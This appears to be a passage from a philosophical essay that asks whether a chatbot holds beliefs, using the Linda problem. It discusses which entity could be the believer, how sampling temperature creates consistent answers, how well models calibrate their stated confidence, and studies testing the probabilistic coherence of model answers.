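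Some of these connections carry information that isn't in the transcript. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the new line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". Similarly, if the chatbot represents Linda as a feminist philosopher when it processes the sketch, it can retrieve that representation later without working it out again from the words. This weakens the explanation that the chatbot is only good at continuity, though a chatbot that was only predicting a character's words could store information about the character in the same way.

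Beckmann and Butlin think these connections favour the virtual instance over the thread. A new model can't use the old model's keys and values, so it has to process the whole transcript and compute its own. If the switch came in the middle of the rhyme, the new model might end the line with "habit". If it came after the answer about Linda, the new model would find "Linda is a feminist philosopher" in the transcript, but might represent it as a hasty guess by the assistant. On their view, the old model's belief would end with the switch, even if the new model repeated the answer.

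The question of dispositional belief is clearest when the conversation pauses. Suppose the user closes the conversation and comes back a week later. The company has probably deleted the keys and values to save memory, so the same model recomputes them from the transcript, with almost exactly the same result. Beckmann and Butlin think we could describe this either as a new instance that reconstructs the history of the old one, or as a single instance whose states are interrupted and then restored.

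During that week, only the weights and a stored text remain of the supposed belief, whereas a sleeping person keeps her belief about Paris in her brain. A representationalist should probably say that the instance has no belief about Linda during the week, unless a sentence in a file counts as one of its representations. A dispositionalist can say that the belief persists, because the system would give the same answer if the user came back. But a system that formed the belief afresh whenever someone reopened the conversation would also give the same answer, and Audi's distinction was meant to separate that sort of case from belief.

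### The persona as the believer

The remaining candidate is the assistant itself, the character that Shiller's guesser writes lines for. It would be an odd candidate if it were as fleeting as a character in charades, but Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for something more stable, a recurring set of dispositions interpretable as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. The main evidence for personas comes from Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their activations. Four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles in Gemma, though Llama needed 19. The main dimension ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. Models started near the assistant's end and moved away only under pressure from the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that this is a single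 study of fairly small models.

They also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the model had drifted into a mystical character. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a ghost in the machine every time. They then edited the stored keys and values at the assistant's earlier words, pushing them back towards the usual assistant, and the model called itself a language model all ten times. The character therefore depends on stored activations as well as on the words in the transcript. A second test suggested that the persona isn't active while the model processes the user's words. If a persona exists only when it is active, it disappears whenever the user speaks. One could answer that it still exists as a disposition during those turns, as a sleeping person's character does.

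Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways for personas to mark the boundaries of a mind. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is in charge. On the *model-persona* view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that are at work whenever a given persona is in charge, in any conversation. The two views and their rivals give different verdicts on whether the same believer is still present after a change:

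| View | The company switches models | The character changes midway | The user opens a new conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thread | Same believer | Same believer | New believer |
| Virtual instance | New believer | Same believer | New believer |
| Instance-persona | New believer | New believer | New believer |
| Model-persona | New believer | New believer | Same believer, if the persona is the same |

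Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the virtual instance and both persona views are serious candidates, but do not choose among them. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a longer list of ways to think of an AI self, including a collective of instances and a lineage of successive models.

The model-persona view is the only one in the table that treats a thousand answers in new conversations as the answers of one believer, so it appeals to anyone who wants to treat the chatbot's consistency as a sign of a lasting belief. But the same persona also answers in the conversation where Linda works at a bank, so this believer would contradict itself as readily as the model as a whole. The persona is a better candidate for holding general beliefs, such as what women with Linda's history tend to become, than for holding a belief about Linda.

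A virtual instance has the sketch, the answer and whatever the model computed from them, but no access to the conversation about the bank. It is therefore the most natural holder of a belief about Linda, but it has no record of answering consistently. To test whether its view of her is stable, we would have to ask again in the same conversation, where its first answer is already part of the text it has to continue.

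## What randomness in sampling shows about belief

The sampler, not any of these possible believers, picks the chatbot's words. So a chatbot might always call Linda a feminist philosopher because the model gives that answer a very high probability, or because the sampler excludes every other answer. A user who sees only the answers can't tell which of these is the reason.

### How a sampler can produce "always"

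The model gives every possible token a score, s. The program then converts the scores into probabilities with this formula, in which T is the temperature:

P(token i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1, so each token's probability is proportional to exp(s/T). At T = 1 the sampler uses the model's own distribution. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scaled scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and a higher temperature narrows them.

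Suppose, for simplicity, that the model chooses between two whole answers. At a temperature of T = 1, it gives "feminist philosopher" a probability of 0.6 and "social worker" 0.4, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At other temperatures, the odds are 1.5^(1/T) to 1. At T = 0.2, they are 1.5^5 to 1, or about 7.6 to 1, so the model answers "feminist philosopher" about 88 percent of the time.

| Temperature | How often "feminist philosopher" appears | Chance that 20 fresh conversations all give it |
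| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 55% | about 1 in 150,000 |
| 1 | 60% | about 1 in 27,000 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 71% |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 100% |

Greedy choice means always taking the token with the highest score. This is called temperature 0, although the formula is undefined at zero. Every row of the table uses the same model, with the same mild preference. Under greedy choice, even a model split 51 to 49 would give the same answer every time.

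Another common method, nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps them from the top down until their total passes a threshold, and draws only from those. With a threshold of 0.9, both answers in the example remain possible. But if the model gave "feminist philosopher" a probability of 0.92, that answer would pass the threshold by itself. The other answer would never appear, though without the cutoff it would appear in about one conversation in twelve.

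Real answers are several tokens long, and greedy choice, which takes the most probable token at each step, doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose the model has a 0.55 probability of starting its answer with "feminist" and a 0.45 probability of answering "social worker". After "feminist", it gives 0.6 to "philosopher" and 0.4 to "activist". "Feminist philosopher" then has a probability of 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, less than the 0.45 for "social worker". Greedy choice would still produce "feminist philosopher" every time.

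So the sampler alone can cause the chatbot to always say that Linda is a feminist philosopher. A greedy sampler is a mimicker, like the man who hates styrofoam, because it makes a model with a mild preference behave as if it had a firm one.

### What twenty identical answers prove

If the chatbot gives an answer at a true rate r, the chance of getting it n times in a row is r^n. For 20 in a row, that chance is 5 percent when r is about 0.86. A user who has seen 20 identical answers in 20 independent conversations can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above about 86 percent. With 100 identical answers in 100 conversations, that bound rises to about 97 percent, but no finite number of conversations can raise it to 100 percent.

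The rate applies to that prompt at that setting. If the temperature was low, much of the consistency came from the sampler, and in the two-answer example we can work out how much. A rate of 86 percent is odds of about 6.2 to 1. If T was 0.2, the model's own odds were 6.2^0.2, or about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 59 percent. So 20 identical answers at that temperature show only that the model itself gives the answer more than about 59 percent of the time. A hundred identical answers raise this only to about 67 percent.

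The conversations also have to be independent. They aren't if the company reuses a stored reply, or if the program starts its random draws from the same seed each time. Under greedy choice there are no random draws, so a thousand fresh conversations repeat the same calculation and show only which token ranked highest at each step, as the first conversation already did.

Counting answers also means deciding which ones are the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual measure of spread, the entropy H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one answer always appears. A chatbot that says "feminist philosopher" 80 percent of the time and "social worker" 20 percent has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If it divides the 80 percent equally among four wordings of the same answer, the entropy rises to 2.32 bits, though only the phrasing has changed. Researchers avoid this by grouping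 sampled answers by meaning before calculating the entropy, a method that *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes as semantic entropy.

### Variation without a random draw

Greedy choice ought to give the same text every time, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from Thinking Machines Lab, examines why. The cause begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

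Rounding makes the results vary only when the order of the additions changes. A company's servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change that order. How busy the servers are can therefore alter a user's answer slightly. Thinking Machines Lab published replacement operations that give the same result whatever the batch size.

These differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. In the two-answer example, the scores differ by about 0.4, normally far more than rounding could change them. If a chatbot at temperature 0 called Linda a feminist philosopher on some days and a social worker on others, the likely explanation would be a near tie between tokens somewhere in the text, and it would be hard to say that the model firmly believed either answer.

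The near tie needn't be in the answer itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the sampler picks every token of that reasoning too. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the lines of reasoning, r, that the model might write:

P(answer) = Σ_r P(r) × P(answer given r)

Suppose the model's reasoning focuses on Linda's degree in 70 percent of conversations and on her concern for social justice in the rest. The model is almost certain to write "feminist philosopher" after the first kind of reasoning and "social worker" after the second. The distribution just before the answer would then show almost no uncertainty in any conversation, because the uncertainty is in which line of reasoning gets sampled earlier.

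Consistency is more impressive in a reasoning model, provided the sampler draws at random. If 20 different lines of reasoning all end with "feminist philosopher", the answer doesn't depend on one chance sequence of words.

### What a split in the answers could mean

Suppose a chatbot, sampled at temperature 1, calls Linda a feminist philosopher in 80 percent of conversations and a social worker in the other 20 percent. This variation doesn't rule out belief, because people don't always express their beliefs perfectly and many beliefs come in degrees.

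An 80/20 split in the model's answers would reflect a credence of 0.8 that Linda is a feminist philosopher only if the model gives answers in proportion to its confidence. A person who was 80 percent sure, and had to give one answer each time, would give the likelier answer every time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) uses a biased coin to explain when a system's answers would instead be proportional. If speakers always report how the coin landed, a good predictor of their reports will assign "heads" a probability equal to the coin's chance of landing heads. Otherwise, the predictor's distribution will match the reports rather than the coin. Much of the writing about women like Linda is by people who find philosophers interesting, so a model trained on it could likewise overstate how many such women become philosophers.

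The model may instead be unsure what the assistant would say. Shiller suggests this reading of work by Yona and colleagues, who measured a model's uncertainty by how much its answers vary across repeated samples and found that models express that uncertainty poorly. He points out that a model can be unsure which answer the assistant will give while predicting that the assistant will be sure of it. The assistant would then confidently answer "philosopher" in most conversations and, just as confidently, "social worker" in the rest. On this reading, the 80/20 split is the model's credence about which answer the assistant will give.

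It's also possible that the model has a settled view and the sampler sometimes draws a token that doesn't fit it, much as a person who knows it is Tuesday occasionally says "Wednesday".

Bets would help tell these explanations apart, whereas lowering the temperature would not, since the minority answer disappears in every case. A system with a credence of 0.8 should risk £3 to win £1 on Linda's being a feminist philosopher, since that bet pays on average at any credence above 0.75. It should refuse to risk £5 to win £1, which requires a credence above 0.83. New evidence about Linda, such as a mention of graduate school, should also change how often the system gives each answer. If the doubt is about the assistant, rewriting the instructions to describe a bolder or more cautious assistant should change those frequencies while the evidence about Linda and the bets stay the same. If the variation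 is noise, the system should bet as if it were nearly certain, and its wrong answers should be scattered among many jobs rather than concentrated on one rival.

If random sampling produces an answer the chatbot rarely gives and the chatbot quickly corrects itself, that would be good evidence of a settled view. If it doesn't correct itself, that is only weak evidence against one, because a model tends to continue from whatever is already in the text.

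### Whether the sampler belongs to the believer

Shiller's main example is a hypothetical model trained mostly on libertarian writing, with some socialist texts mixed in. With ordinary sampling, it reliably completes "taxation is" with "theft", while giving a small probability to "just". It can do this without taking a side, but it has to model both views because training penalises it if it ignores the socialist texts. Its steady answer reflects which texts are more common in its training data.

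He compares the task to predicting what share of students will pick each option on a college admission test. The predictor has to know the right answers, which mistakes are tempting, and how hard each question is. Most of the work might go into estimating how many students pick the unpopular options. Similarly, a model might do more computation to give "just" its small probability than to give "theft" its large one, so we can't assume that the most likely token expresses the model's real view.

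Suppose engineers trained a model to give 75 percent to "foo" and 24 percent to "bar" after every noun, the reverse after any other word, and the last 1 percent to normal words. A sampler that discarded "foo" and "bar" would produce nearly the same text as an ordinary chatbot. Shiller sees no reason to credit this model with less thought than an ordinary one, and concludes that raw probabilities are irrelevant. The example shows that a high probability isn't the same as confidence. But once the sampler has discarded "foo" and "bar", the relative probabilities of the remaining words determine the text as before, so they could still carry information about what the model represents as true.

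Shiller finds it strange and troubling that the sampler has so much control over what we think the system thinks. The sampler is a short script that people write by hand and can change without touching the model. It could always pick the third most probable token, or let a focus group choose.

The sampler contains no information about Linda, which is a good reason not to count it as part of the believer. If a sampler that always took the model's third choice made the chatbot call her a lawyer, nobody would say that the model thought she was one. But anyone who attributes the belief to the whole chatbot because of its behaviour can't easily exclude the sampler, since it helps produce all of that behaviour. With a greedy sampler, the whole chatbot is disposed to say "feminist philosopher" every time.

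The sampler's pick also becomes part of the conversation, so everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. A virtual instance whose model is split 60 to 40 has no settled view of Linda before it answers. If the sampler draws "feminist philosopher" and the instance then treats Linda as a philosopher, the random draw helped to produce its belief, and another instance might have formed the opposite belief from the same sketch. Greedy choice would make every instance form the same belief.

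### A constant guess is not yet a belief

Greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable continuation, even when another is almost as probable. That looks a lot like how people guess, and people don't always believe their guesses.

On the threshold view, also called the Lockean thesis, to believe a claim is to have a high enough credence in it. The view fits the belief that Paris is in France, which nobody doubts much. If the threshold is 0.9, someone with a credence of 0.6 that Linda is a feminist philosopher doesn't believe it, even if they give that answer a thousand times in a row when forced to choose.

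Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, think that ordinary belief is weaker than this. They describe Latif, a student choosing between four law schools. Going by past students, the chance that he will pick Yale is 38 percent, Harvard 30, Stanford 20 and New York University 12. "Yale" is a natural guess, though it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" is fine too. "Not Yale" is a strange answer to the question of where he will go, even though it is 62 percent likely to be true.

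Their explanation is that a guesser wants to be right but also wants to say something informative, and the two aims compete. They measure a guess p by its expected value as an answer:

value of p = P(p) × J^(Q_p)

P(p) is the probability that the guess is true. Q_p is the share of the possible complete answers that the guess rules out, so "Yale" rules out 3/4 of them and "Yale or Harvard" 1/2. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. At J = 1 only truth matters, and the best guess is that Latif will go to one of the four. "Yale" becomes the best guess once J is above 10.25. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, describe trading accuracy against specificity as a popular recent way to analyse guessing, so the idea doesn't depend on this formula.

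The formula gives another explanation of the original Linda experiment. If the question is whether Linda is a feminist and whether she is a bank teller, there are four complete answers. "Feminist bank teller" rules out three of them, and "bank teller" rules out two. The conjunction is therefore the better guess when P(feminist given bank teller) is greater than 1/J^(1/4). If that probability is 0.8, J only has to exceed 2.44, much less than the value needed to guess "Yale". Dorst and Mandelkern think the students rated the statements as guesses when they should have rated them as probabilities. This would fit the student who thought the experimenters had only asked for her opinion.

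The account predicts that the error should become more common as the added detail becomes more likely. Tentori and Crupi (2012) asked people to compare "Mark is a scientist" with "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery", and varied how many of the 100 tickets he held. When he held more tickets, more people rated the conjunction as more probable. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation from resemblance has trouble accounting for this, because holding a lottery ticket doesn't make anyone resemble a scientist. For their own description of Linda, however, the rankings by resemblance and by probability were almost identical, so both explanations may be partly right.

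The chatbot's answer is harder to defend as a guess. In the illustrative figures from earlier, Linda has a 90 percent chance of being a feminist and a 5 percent chance of being a philosopher. If the question is whether she is each of these things, "a feminist but not a philosopher" is exactly as informative as "a feminist philosopher" and at least 17 times as likely, so no value of J makes the chatbot's answer the better one. But the user asked what Linda *is*, which could be a question about her job, with dozens of possible answers. In that case, "philosopher" is the best single guess if no other job is more than 5 percent likely, but not if, say, "social worker" is 8 percent likely.

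Dorst and Mandelkern support Ben Holguín's proposal that believing something, relative to a question, means that it follows from your best guess about that question. We do say "I think he'll go to Yale" without being at all sure. In this weak sense, a chatbot whose best guess is always that Linda is a philosopher could believe it at a credence of 5 percent. The belief depends on the question, however, and if asked whether or not Linda is a philosopher, the same chatbot with the same credences should say that she probably isn't. This is a good use of the word "think", but it's very different from the belief that Paris is in France, which we expect to stay the same when the question changes. Dorst and Mandelkern allow that there may be a stronger kind of belief, something like being sure, but always making the same guess isn't evidence that a chatbot has it.

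They also argue that people routinely *assert* their best guesses, as when someone says flatly that a concert will go ahead in the rain. If so, we can't infer much about the chatbot's confidence from the lack of a "probably" in its answer, since it learned to talk from people who state their guesses flatly.

### Whether stated confidence matches the answers

Asking the chatbot how sure it is helps tell a guess from a firm belief only if its stated confidence corresponds to something else about it, such as how often it gives that answer.

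In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) asked models multiple-choice questions about probability. They then turned each question into an unfinished sentence and compared the models' answers with the probabilities the models gave to its possible endings. The first version of the paper called these probabilities the model's "revealed belief". The current version covers ten open models, the newest from 2025.

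In one case, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff. Combining the figures gives a worker called Sam about an 11 percent chance of anxiety and a 15 percent chance of burnout. When asked for the probability of anxiety, the model gave the correct option a probability of 99.96 percent. But it also gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08 percent when completing a sentence about what Sam was most likely to suffer from. In its justification, it then calculated both figures correctly and still concluded that anxiety was most likely.

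This is close to the Linda case. Even at T = 1, without a low temperature to make its answers more consistent, the model would say "anxiety" in 99 conversations out of 100, though it could calculate that this diagnosis was only 11 percent likely. Near-perfect consistency therefore doesn't require high confidence in any ordinary sense, and in this case the answer wasn't the best guess. The design does favour a hasty answer, because the model had to name the condition before calculating the probability.

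The same researchers found that models gave the six faces almost equal probabilities when predicting the roll of a fair die. If the prompt mentioned an earlier roll, which makes no difference to a fair die, the models shifted towards repeating that number or avoiding it. Adding one irrelevant sentence to a prompt can therefore make a model's accurate probabilities badly wrong.

Small models are particularly unreliable at reporting their own confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by token probabilities on the same questions. The worst failures came when a model's probability was spread over several answers but it still reported very high confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that chatbots with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum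 confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The study tried to train one such model, Gemma 3 4B, to report how consistent its own answers were. The planned method failed, but it worked after a later change.

Larger models can be overconfident too. *Position* (2026) treats stated confidence as a model's description of its own expected behaviour, and cites findings that reinforcement learning can make the description less accurate. Training can also improve it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a training method on models that answered each question several times. The researchers compared the average confidence stated with the majority answer to actual accuracy. With the method, the typical gap fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar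 ones.

Most of this research compares a model's confidence with its correctness, which doesn't help with Linda because her job has no correct answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the usual assumption that a confident model gives stable answers, and notes that some researchers compare several models because a single model can be consistently wrong. For Linda, the relevant comparison is between what the chatbot says about its confidence and what else it does.

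*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* provides the most encouraging evidence on that. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's belief about each case from many different responses and checked how well it predicted the model's other outputs. They then measured how much of this predictive success they could recover by asking the model once for a probability. They recovered over 90 percent for the best models but much less for weak ones, whose inferred beliefs were also less coherently related to what they did.

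A useful test would be to ask a capable chatbot, in a fresh conversation, how likely it is that Linda is a feminist philosopher. If it said 5 percent, the answer it always gives to the original question would look like a guess. If it said 95 percent, that would be some evidence of a firm belief, but the overconfidence that makes a chatbot name a job the sketch doesn't mention could also make it claim to be sure.

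## Whether the answer survives rewording, implication and challenge

Unlike repeating the original question, asking the chatbot how sure it is gives it a new question, and we can learn more from other new questions. If the chatbot believes that Linda is a feminist philosopher, the belief should affect what it writes when the user rephrases the question, asks about something that follows from the answer, asks for probabilities, or objects.

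| Test | What the user might ask | What we would expect from a believer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | "How would you sum up who Linda is today?", or in French, "D'après ce portrait, qui est Linda ?" | The same answer in other words |
| Implication | "Has Linda read any feminist theory?" | Yes, almost certainly |
| Conjunction rule | "How likely is it that Linda is a philosopher?" and, separately, "How likely is it that she is a feminist philosopher?" | A second figure no higher than the first |
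| Challenge without evidence | "I don't think that's right." | The same answer, perhaps with a reason |

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) suggests a way to measure how much evidence such questions provide. It distinguishes structured from unstructured belief, and estimates the odds of one against the other from whether a model is consistently right about both a fact and related facts. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot with a structured belief about Linda would give an answer that fits the belief to 95 percent of related questions, while a chatbot that only repeats a phrase would do so for 60 percent. If the questions are independent, five fitting answers multiply the odds of a structured belief by (0.95/0.6)^5, or about 10. Repeating the original question leaves the odds unchanged, because both chatbots would always say that Linda is a feminist philosopher.

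By this reasoning, the question about feminist theory is a rather weak test. A woman who majored in philosophy and cared about discrimination has probably read some feminist theory even if she now works in a bank, so a chatbot with no view about her job would also say yes. "Does Linda spend most of her working week on philosophy?" is a better test, because the sketch alone gives little reason to say yes.

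Rewording a question can change what it asks. "What does Linda do for a living?" asks only about her job, while "What is Linda?" is broader, so a sensible person might answer one and decline the other. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) summarises work by Moore and colleagues, who reworded, translated and reformatted questions and found that models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones. Linda's job isn't controversial, but it isn't a simple fact either, since the sketch leaves it open.

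Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's belief stayed the same as the text continued. They used multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct, so that a model couldn't fail through ignorance. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, though models with that training also made more logical errors. Making models larger did not by itself improve consistency. A chatbot might therefore keep its view of Linda throughout a conversation and still reason badly from it, so rewording and implication need separate tests.

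### Language models on the Linda problem

The conjunction rule has been used as a test the longest, because psychologists gave language models the original Linda problem early on. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is an active feminist. It chose the feminist bank teller, as most people do. GPT-3 answered six of twelve classic problems correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six.

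GPT-3 had probably read about these problems during training, which may be why its answers look like human reasoning. Small changes to the problems produced errors that people don't make. In one problem, 15 percent of a city's cabs are blue and 85 percent are green. When Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20 percent. In another, GPT-3 had to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. It chose the right two, but chose a different pair when the same cards came in another order. Binz and Schulz had set the temperature to 0, so asking the same question again would only have produced the same answer.

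Researchers then began changing the details of the Linda problem. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) renamed her Marta and made her 33 in an informal trial with ChatGPT, which avoided the error and could also explain the Linda problem accurately. The paper raised the question of whether ChatGPT had reasoned its way to the answer or had imitated people well enough to give the expected one. The trial couldn't settle this, because the problem was still easy to recognize with a new name and two extra years. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) replaced Linda with Bob, a keen cyclist who studied environmental science, and asked whether he was more likely to work for a renewable energy company or to work for one and also belong to an environmental group.

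*Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a study in which Suri and colleagues replaced the Linda story with one about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in the corner of a café. GPT-3.5 made conjunction errors in this study. People who chose the right option understood that a conjunction is less probable than its parts, but GPT-3.5 apparently made its choice because the woman had not confirmed that she was interested in reading.

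Familiarity with the Linda problem can also harm a model's answers. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added a sentence to the sketch of Linda saying she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. The prompt contains the answer, and neither option is a conjunction. The paper nevertheless includes the solution by OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, among its examples of corrupted answers, under the label "reasoning delirium".

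In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that takes a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original problem, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an adapted version with the same logic.

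Jev always selects the option it gives the highest probability, which could explain some of this uniformity. But its preferences were also strong. It gave the correct option an average probability of about 90 percent in the original version and under 3 percent in the adapted one. A user who had seen only the original would have had good reason to be very confident that Jev would keep answering that version correctly, but would have learned almost nothing about whether it followed the conjunction rule.

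Imperatrice and colleagues then tested Jev on 30 more scenarios, and it broke the rule in 54 percent of 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. Reversing the order of the options also affected its accuracy, which moved between 0 and 100 percent in two scenarios. They note that the results don't prove that Jev had memorised the original problem. Jev is a single model of an unusual type, built for fast decisions, so its failure rate isn't a guide to what a leading chatbot would do. The experiment matters here because Jev repeated itself perfectly on two versions of one problem, with opposite results.

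But breaking the rule would not in itself show that a chatbot has no beliefs about Linda. Tversky and Kahneman's students presumably ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller because they took Linda to be a feminist. Their error is some evidence that they believed this, though it undermines the idea that each student had a definite credence for every statement on the list. A chatbot that made the same error could likewise have the opinion that Linda is a feminist without having a usable probability that she works in a bank.

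### Probabilities that don't fit together

The conjunction rule is only one of the constraints on probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested several more by asking four models about 24 pairs of future events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked separately for the probability of each event and of various combinations, then checked the answers against identities such as

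P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Coherent probabilities satisfy the identity P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). If A is "Linda is a feminist" and B is "Linda is a philosopher", the figures 0.9, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.91, in that order, would satisfy it. The models' answers often broke such identities, in a pattern similar to the one psychologists find in people. Larger models came closer to coherence, but none achieved it.

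Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. On this theory, a person has coherent probabilities underneath but can consult them only by drawing a few samples, as if recalling a few cases. She then combines the samples with a prior expectation that pulls her answer towards the middle of the scale. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

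(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β),

where N is the number of samples and β is the strength of the prior. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, add that, on this account, people draw fewer samples for conjunctions, so the prior affects those answers more.

This is enough to produce the Linda error. Suppose a student's underlying probabilities are 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller". If β is 1 and she draws ten samples for the single statement and five for the conjunction, her average answer is 1.5/12, or 12.5 percent, for "bank teller" and 1.2/7, or about 17 percent, for "feminist bank teller". Her average answers break the rule even though her underlying probabilities follow it.

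If models work in a similar way, a chatbot's inconsistent figures about Linda could come from a consistent internal state. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this theory for language models, but they acknowledge that their data also fit a rival theory in which random noise distorts the answers. A representationalist would want to look inside the model instead. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) did so with probes and checked whether the resulting beliefs satisfied four inequalities at once. No model met all four in more than 0.206 percent of cases on any subject. But the tolerance was one part in a hundred million, so this mainly shows that exact coherence is too much to expect.

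Some failures are too large for a strict tolerance to explain. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a label applied to a text and, in a separate request, whether it did *not* apply. Judged by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its first token, the open model Qwen3.8-27B favoured "no" for both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote out its probabilities instead, both fell on the same side of one half in only 57 pairs. Jev, which they also tested, gave two probabilities on the same side of one half in 32 pairs.

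A chatbot with this fault could deny in every fresh conversation that Linda is a philosopher, and deny just as reliably that she isn't one. Both answers would pass a test of repetition, but we couldn't tell from them what the chatbot believed. The two ways of questioning Qwen also gave different results, and if one method makes the same model look much less coherent than another, a poor result may be partly the fault of the method.

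A study by Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates unstable answers from answers that are steady but don't fit together. It tests the law of total probability, which says that the probability of a claim must equal the sum over the possible ways in which it could be true. For Linda, we might ask whether she went to graduate school:

P(philosopher) = P(graduate school) × P(philosopher given graduate school) + P(no graduate school) × P(philosopher given no graduate school).

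A chatbot might say that Linda has a 0.2 probability of having gone to graduate school, a 0.25 probability of being a philosopher if she went, and no chance of being one if she didn't. Together, these answers imply a 0.05 probability that she is a philosopher. If the chatbot says 0.9 when asked directly, its answer depends on how the user divides up the question.

Potash put each part of such sums to seven recent models in separate conversations. The models were given short records and had to infer something unstated, such as whether a news source was careful. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. On average, their direct answers were within 2 percentage points of the figures their other answers implied. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap equivalent to about 9 points near the middle of the scale.

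Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings. Two models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's gap mostly varied with the wording and tended to average out. Much of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings, and its direction differed between questions. We would expect the first pattern from someone who has an opinion and expresses it imprecisely. The second is harder to reconcile with a single opinion, because rewording the question doesn't bring the answers closer together.

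Irrelevant details can also make a model's probabilities less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about stock returns and calculated how much an opponent could be certain of winning by betting against the stated probabilities. This guaranteed profit is zero if the probabilities are coherent. It varied about a hundredfold between models, and adding irrelevant context could increase it tenfold. Mentioning the colour of Linda's bicycle in her description shouldn't change how coherent the chatbot's probabilities are, but for some models it might.

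Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be coherent without being accurate. One who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent. Similarly, a chatbot could be certain that Linda is a feminist philosopher, and certain of everything that follows from this, and pass every test of probabilistic coherence while going far beyond what the sketch of her supports. Such a chatbot would be dogmatic, but that wouldn't rule out belief, since dogmatic people have beliefs.

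### Giving way to evidence and giving way to pressure

A chatbot that drops its answer when shown real evidence against it looks more like a believer. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* allow such a change, and Shanahan's condition requires that a system be able to make it. A recorded message would repeat "feminist philosopher" whatever the user revealed about Linda.

Bayes' rule says how much an answer should move. In terms of odds,

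new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose the chatbot gives odds of 9 to 1 that Linda is a philosopher, which is a credence of 90 percent. The user says that Linda has worked in a bank since she graduated, which is 90 times as likely if Linda isn't a philosopher. The odds should then fall to 0.1 to 1, or about 9 percent. If the user says only "I don't think that's right", and would be equally likely to say so whether or not Linda was a philosopher, the odds should stay at 9 to 1. If the user is twice as likely to say this when the answer is wrong, the credence should fall to about 82 percent.

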